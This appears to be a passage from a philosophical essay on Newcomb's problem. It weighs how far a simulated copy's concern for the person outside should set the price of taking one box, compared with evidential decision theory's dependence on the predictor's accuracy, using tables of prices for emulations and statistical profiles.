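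Elga rejects the corresponding proposal for probabilities because it would require people to change their beliefs without new evidence. For example, someone might be undecided between wearing a rain poncho and a suede jacket. If they chose the poncho, they would have to become confident that it was going to rain, even though their choice is not evidence about the weather.

This objection is strong if the range comes from the odds that you are the model, but weaker if it comes from how much you care about the person outside. By refusing to give up 50 cents so that someone can have a dollar, you may be deciding how much that person matters to you, which doesn't require evidence about the world. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, defends treating choices between conflicting values as choices under indeterminacy, which suggests that the same rules could cover an unsettled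 level of concern.

Williams uses narrowing to deal with a second offer from the broker. After Alpha has invested, the broker offers to return half his money if he cancels the payment to the person who comes out. If Alpha accepts, he will have lost $50 for nothing. But by investing he has ruled out the sharpenings on which he doesn't survive, and on the others he should refuse the refund.

We can use the boxes to restate a problem Elga found with this approach. Suppose that only 0.1 and 0.9 are admissible and that the transparent box holds $500,000. Someone offers you $1,000 to put off your decision for five minutes. You would still have both options afterwards, so you should obviously take the money. But you know you will then choose at random, with a 50% chance of each.

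| Option | Value if w = 0.1 | Value if w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box now | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Take both boxes now | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Wait, then choose at random | $301,000 | $701,000 |

Waiting isn't best for either weight, so Caprice forbids it. Williams agrees that this is the wrong advice and offers several ways to avoid it. One is to use each weight to rank complete plans for everything you might later face. At 0.9 the best plan is to wait and then take one box, which is worth $901,000. At 0.1 it is to wait and then take both, which is worth $501,000, so you should wait in either case. The drawback is that real people don't have plans for every contingency, and they explain their choices by what they believe and want at the time.

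Williams's more ambitious proposal is that choosing an act really is a way of making up your mind about the indeterminate question. When you evaluate waiting at a weight of 0.9, you assume you will later do what is rational at that weight, so you expect to take one box. He is attracted to this proposal but doesn't want his whole theory to depend on it. Anyone who adopted it could end up with a much narrower range of weights and would have to admit narrowing it arbitrarily.

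In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams surveys approaches to cases where it is indeterminate what you ought to do, and says it isn't yet clear which of them will turn out to be right.

### What a decision theory has to supply

A well-defined decision theory may permit more than one act, but it is reasonable to require that it permit at least one in every fully described problem. Caprice meets this requirement once the defender supplies a set of weights, so the objector's remark about functions doesn't refute a defender who adopts Caprice. The defender would also have to say whether Caprice applies to single acts or to plans, since that determines whether you may refuse both of the dealer's offers.

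It is harder for the defender to say which weights are admissible. The range from 0.1 to 0.9 was only an example, and nothing in the simulation argument supports those limits. Elga mentions a suggestion that the limits might be vague. That vagueness wouldn't matter in the standard problem if even the lowest admissible weight were clearly above 0.001. If every weight from zero upwards is admissible, the theory is still well defined, but Caprice permits both choices whatever sum is in the transparent box.

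To recommend one box in the standard problem, the defender therefore needs a reason to exclude weights of 0.001 or less. The defender has not yet shown that a weight of zero would be a mistake for someone who shares the objector's view of continuity.

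## Whether this arbitrariness is worse than dependence on the predictor's accuracy

The defender can put off defending any particular range of weights by arguing that the objector's own view is no better. Anyone who takes one box because the predictor is usually right also makes their choice depend on a number. The defender earlier asked why, if your identification with imperfect copies may be arbitrary, your actions may not depend just as arbitrarily on how close Omega is to perfect. Likewise, your choice changes suddenly only if your concern for copies drops suddenly when they stop being exact, and the defender saw no reason to condemn one discontinuity and not the other.

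These questions could support the modest claim that the price jumps or slopes because your identification does, so an odd price is not an additional fault. They could also support the more ambitious claim that basing your choice on the predictor's accuracy is as arbitrary as basing it on the identification weight w. If so, the objection would also apply to evidential decision theory (EDT).

The ambitious claim has a problem, because EDT leaves only the value of q open, whereas the defender lacks both a measure of likeness and a rule for turning likeness into w. Under EDT, the most someone should give up to take one box is (2q − 1) × $1,000,000, which follows from the payoffs and the rule of maximising expected value. Suppose someone used the tenth power of 2q − 1 instead. At 90% accuracy, they would give up only about $107,000. If the transparent box held $400,000, they would take both boxes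 and could expect $500,000, when taking one box would give them an expected $900,000. An evidential decision theorist can call that a mistake, but the defender can't say the same about someone whose w is the tenth power of likeness.

### What a record can settle

You can estimate q by watching the predictor. Suppose Ruth and Tom have never seen a particular predictor at work. Ruth expects it to be right 50% of the time, and holds that opinion as firmly as if she had seen one correct prediction and one mistake. Tom expects 90%, as if he had seen nine correct predictions and one mistake. They then watch the same predictions, and three in four are right, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

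| Predictions watched | Ruth's estimate of q | Tom's estimate of q | Ruth's price | Tom's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | $0 | $800,000 |
| 100 | 74.5% | 76.4% | $490,196 | $527,273 |
| 1,000 | 74.95% | 75.15% | $499,002 | $502,970 |

Their prices start $800,000 apart and end less than $4,000 apart.

Now suppose they agree about the predictor, but Ruth thinks w should be 0.2 and Tom thinks it should be 0.7. Watching more predictions won't settle their disagreement. They could offer people different sums and work out what weight each person acts on. For example, when the influence e is 1, someone who will give up $300,000 but not $310,000 has a w of about 0.3. But Ruth and Tom disagree about what weight people ought to have, and this measures only the weight they do have. Evidence about the model's memories or consciousness may help them estimate the probability that you are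 the model, but it won't settle how much a rough copy should care about the person outside.

Depending on accuracy is also a problem, because you have to know which people's record applies to you and how many of them made each choice. Chris_Leong (2018), in *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, adds that it is usually implausible to treat an imperfect predictor as perfect some of the time and random the rest, because its success will vary with how people decide. Even a predictor that knew an agent's source code would probably not know exactly what the agent was observing. If no record applies to you, Ruth and Tom may never agree about q either.

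A commenter on MacAskill's critique of functional decision theory (FDT) offers a version of the parity reply that relies on this. MacAskill objects that FDT's recommendations are often indeterminate. The commenter replies that a Bayesian already regards the probabilities in a decision problem as deeply indeterminate, so the extra indeterminacy may seem less bad, and that what would follow if your algorithm had a different output could also be subjective. But the commenter concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse. Already having many ways to go wrong is no reason to accept more.

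The concession applies to w as well. Suppose the predictor runs a perfect simulation, but a careless assistant sometimes fills the wrong box, and reasonable people put the overall accuracy anywhere from 85% to 95%. The price under EDT could then be anywhere from $700,000 to $900,000. If nothing settles how much the simulation should care about the person outside, and w could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the defender's price could range from $70,000 to $810,000. Now suppose a longer record shows that the accuracy is exactly 90%. The price under EDT is then $800,000, but the defender's could still range from $80,000 to $720,000.

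### How much a small error costs

The price seems to be more sensitive to the predictor's accuracy, q, than to w when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Raising q from 0.55 to 0.56 raises the price by a fifth, from $100,000 to $120,000, while raising w from 0.55 to 0.56 raises it by less than 2%.

| Accuracy rises | Price rises | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.51 to 0.52 | From $20,000 to $40,000 | 100% |
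| From 0.55 to 0.56 | From $100,000 to $120,000 | 20% |
| From 0.75 to 0.76 | From $500,000 to $520,000 | 4% |
| From 0.99 to 1 | From $980,000 to $1,000,000 | 2% |

In dollars, though, the increase is $20,000 in every row. The percentages are large near chance only because the price there is small. The price is proportional to 2q − 1, which measures how far the predictor beats chance, just as it is proportional to w.

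Still, a long record may leave the price uncertain. After 2,500 predictions, an estimate of about 55% will typically be wrong by about one percentage point, or $20,000. In the standard problem, the choice changes when q passes 0.5005, and you would need about a million predictions to bring the typical error down to 0.0005, the gap between that threshold and chance. But mistakes so close to the threshold lose little money. If q is really 0.501, the price is $2,000, and someone who wrongly takes both boxes loses $1,000 on average. By comparison, the difference between a w of 0.1 and a w of 0.9 can be worth $800,000. And if no value of w is correct, choosing one value over another can't be a mistake, even with that much money at stake.

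The last row of the table bears on perfect predictors, which many people think deserve special treatment. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think the predictor's infallibility makes a difference, and that people who think so are under a well-documented cognitive illusion. EDT's prices are consistent with this, since the last percentage point of accuracy is worth the same $20,000 as any other.

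An exact model is different from an infallible predictor, so this is not an argument against a defender who identifies only with exact models. A predictor with an exact simulation still makes mistakes if its assistant is careless, while one with a rough model may happen to be right every time. The defender draws the line based on what the model is, so they may be wrong about identity without being mistaken about certainty.

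### Ever better emulations and ever better profiles

The objector said that the advice for a perfect predictor should be the limit of the advice for imperfect ones, whatever process they use, because every perfect process can be described simply as perfect. To test this, suppose two companies build predictors. One builds simulations of your brain, each more like you than the last. The other builds statistical profiles of you from data such as what you buy and how you answer questionnaires. These profiles have no experiences, so you can be sure that you aren't one of them.

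Suppose the companies' predictors improve at the same rate and are equally accurate about both choices. An emulation's choice determines what goes in the opaque box, and an emulation with a likeness of s matches your choice with probability (1 + s)/2. If w equals s, each emulation's price is the same as under EDT. The table also includes a much steeper rule.

| Accuracy | Price under EDT | Price for the emulation if w = s¹⁰ | Price for the profile if w = 0 |
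|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | $500,000 | $977 | $0 |
| 0.9 | $800,000 | $107,374 | $0 |
| 0.99 | $980,000 | $817,073 | $0 |
| 0.999 | $998,000 | $980,179 | $0 |
| Limit | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Even with the steep rule, the price for the emulations approaches $1,000,000 as they improve, so if the objector wanted only a smooth approach to the price for a perfect emulation, the defender can provide it. The price for the profiles doesn't jump either, because it stays at $0. But the companies' predictors become equally good, and the defender would still pay almost $1,000,000 for the emulations and nothing for the profiles.

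The objector wanted one limit for every kind of predictor. The defender thinks your choice should depend on how the predictor works, so insisting on a single limit assumes the defender is wrong. But the defender was less confident than this suggests. They said taking a limit hadn't occurred to them and might defeat their argument that the predictor's method matters.

They then said they weren't sure what else they would believe if they had seen enough evidence to be almost perfectly certain that Omega was always right. They also doubted that anyone could have that much evidence, because there would always be some chance, perhaps one in ten billion, that they were a simulation talking to something other than Omega. But taking a limit doesn't require the predictor's accuracy to reach 100%. If it were one part in ten billion short, the price under EDT would be only two hundredths of a cent short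 of $1,000,000, while the defender's price for a profile would still be $0.

A better reply is that the profiles might not be able to improve indefinitely. If Aaronson is right that nothing can reliably predict you without having all your memories, the second company will eventually have to build emulations too, and both prices would then approach $1,000,000. But the profiles would have to start counting as you at some stage between a questionnaire and a copy, and the defender has no rule for when that happens or how fast w should rise. Aaronson is also not obviously right about everyone. An old friend may predict almost everything you do without having all your memories, and you don't take that as a reason to wonder whether you are one of your friend's thoughts.

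The objector also has to ask for predictors that become more accurate for each choice separately, for a reason that has nothing to do with identity. A predictor that always predicts two boxes can be very accurate overall, even though the price under EDT is $0. A commenter in another forum discussion gives an example of why a predictor might work this way. Alf is 99% likely to take both boxes, and a detailed simulation is right about him only 90% of the time, so the predictor does better by always predicting two boxes, just as a weather forecaster in a desert does best by always predicting no rain.

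### Whether the predictor's method should matter

Two participants in a further discussion disagreed about a predictor that is right 90% of the time. One thought you couldn't decide what to do from that figure alone, because you should take both boxes if the predictor relies on psychological tests you took as a child, but only one if it simulates you perfectly and then adds random errors. The other replied that every problem leaves out some details and you have to decide based on what you know, and that the predictor couldn't be right 90% of the time if people consistently beat it by thinking about the childhood tests. The first answered that it could, as long as only one person in ten thought that way.

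That answer is correct. Suppose the tests indicate that everyone will take one box, so the predictor fills every box, but one person in ten thinks about the tests, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. The predictor is right about the other nine, but its 90% accuracy doesn't apply to people who reason as the tenth did. Their box is full whatever they do, so if they know this, EDT also recommends taking both.

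An evidential decision theorist can therefore agree that the method matters, because it helps you estimate the predictor's accuracy about people like you. For the defender, the method has to matter even after everyone agrees on that accuracy. Suppose you don't know your test results, and both predictors are right about 90% of people like you, whichever choice those people make. Under EDT, you would pay up to $800,000 against either predictor. The defender would pay nothing against the predictor that uses tests and up to $800,000 against the one that uses a simulation.

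A participant in the original exchange suggested a reason for distinguishing such cases. Your decisions come partly from conscious deliberation and partly from unconscious factors you can't control. An imperfect Omega, even a very accurate one, might see only the unconscious factors. You should then try as hard as you can to take both boxes, though you might not succeed. But if Omega can see even part of your deliberation, you should usually take one. This reason seems more natural than the defender's. It depends on whether the prediction responds to your reasoning, not on identity, since even a model that nobody would mistake for you could respond to your reasoning.

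Causal decision theorists also have to ask when the prediction was made. They would not commit to one box as adults if the predictor had read their genes at birth. But Cooper and colleagues point out that if you instead imagine yourself before birth, somehow able to choose your own genes, you should choose ones that will make you take one box. The predictor's accuracy is the same in both cases.

The objector was therefore wrong to treat dependence on the predictor's method as a contradiction. The dependence doesn't have to be abrupt either, because uncertainty about the method can make the price change gradually, as it did under FDT. The commenter who discussed Bayesian indeterminacy also imagined a coin that determines which of two causal structures you are in, without changing the evidence. Suppose the coin makes the predictor use the simulation with probability r and the tests otherwise.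 A thirder who cares fully about the person outside will give up r × $800,000. But the coin doesn't help with a single model that is partway between a simulation and a profile.

### If accuracy fixes the weight

The defender might instead let the predictor's accuracy, q, determine w. A causal reasoner gives up the same sum as an EDT reasoner only if w × e equals 2q − 1. At 90% accuracy, an emulation that fully controls the box (e = 1) must have a w of 0.8, however closely it resembles you. The defender no longer has to measure likeness or choose between s, s² and s¹⁰, and w becomes as easy to estimate as accuracy.

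This would make the ambitious claim true, but the defender would lose most of what distinguished the simulation argument. The rule applies to profiles too, so at 90% accuracy w × e has to be 0.8 even for a file of questionnaire answers. The prices for both companies' predictors would then approach $1,000,000, as the objector wanted, and it would no longer matter how a predictor worked. The defender would also struggle to explain why you should identify with a file when you know you aren't one. You could leave w out and calculate the price directly from q.

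The rule has odd consequences for people who don't fully care about the person outside. Suppose the predictor uses a perfect simulation and a careless assistant, and is right 90% of the time. The influence is 0.8, so w has to be 1. You can then make up for weaker concern only by raising the odds that you are the model.

| Concern for the person outside | Odds of being the model needed for w = 1 | Credence that you are the model |
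|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 0 | No odds are high enough | None |

But caring less about someone is not evidence that you are a simulation of them. Cooper and colleagues rule out this adjustment by assuming that your beliefs about who you are don't depend on your utility function. If the odds stay even, someone who cares half as much will give up $400,000, and the predictor's record can't show that they should care more.

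The ambitious claim therefore fails unless its defender gives up the idea that a model's likeness to you, or what the model is, determines how far you identify with it. The modest claim survives because, if you have a settled level of concern for each kind of model, the price has one value for each predictor, and a jump in the price is no more objectionable than the jump in concern that caused it. Someone who finds the jump in concern absurd will have the same objection to the jump in price.

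To establish more than this, the defender would need an argument about how much a near-copy ought to care about the person it resembles, and that argument couldn't simply start from the price that seems right. The defender could argue that a model should remain committed to whatever the person wanted before the predictor scanned them. The model would then care fully about the person even if it only roughly resembled them. This still wouldn't raise the price for a statistical profile. No decision theory can tell us whether a profile could ever predict people almost perfectly without having experiences of its own, because that is a question about minds.
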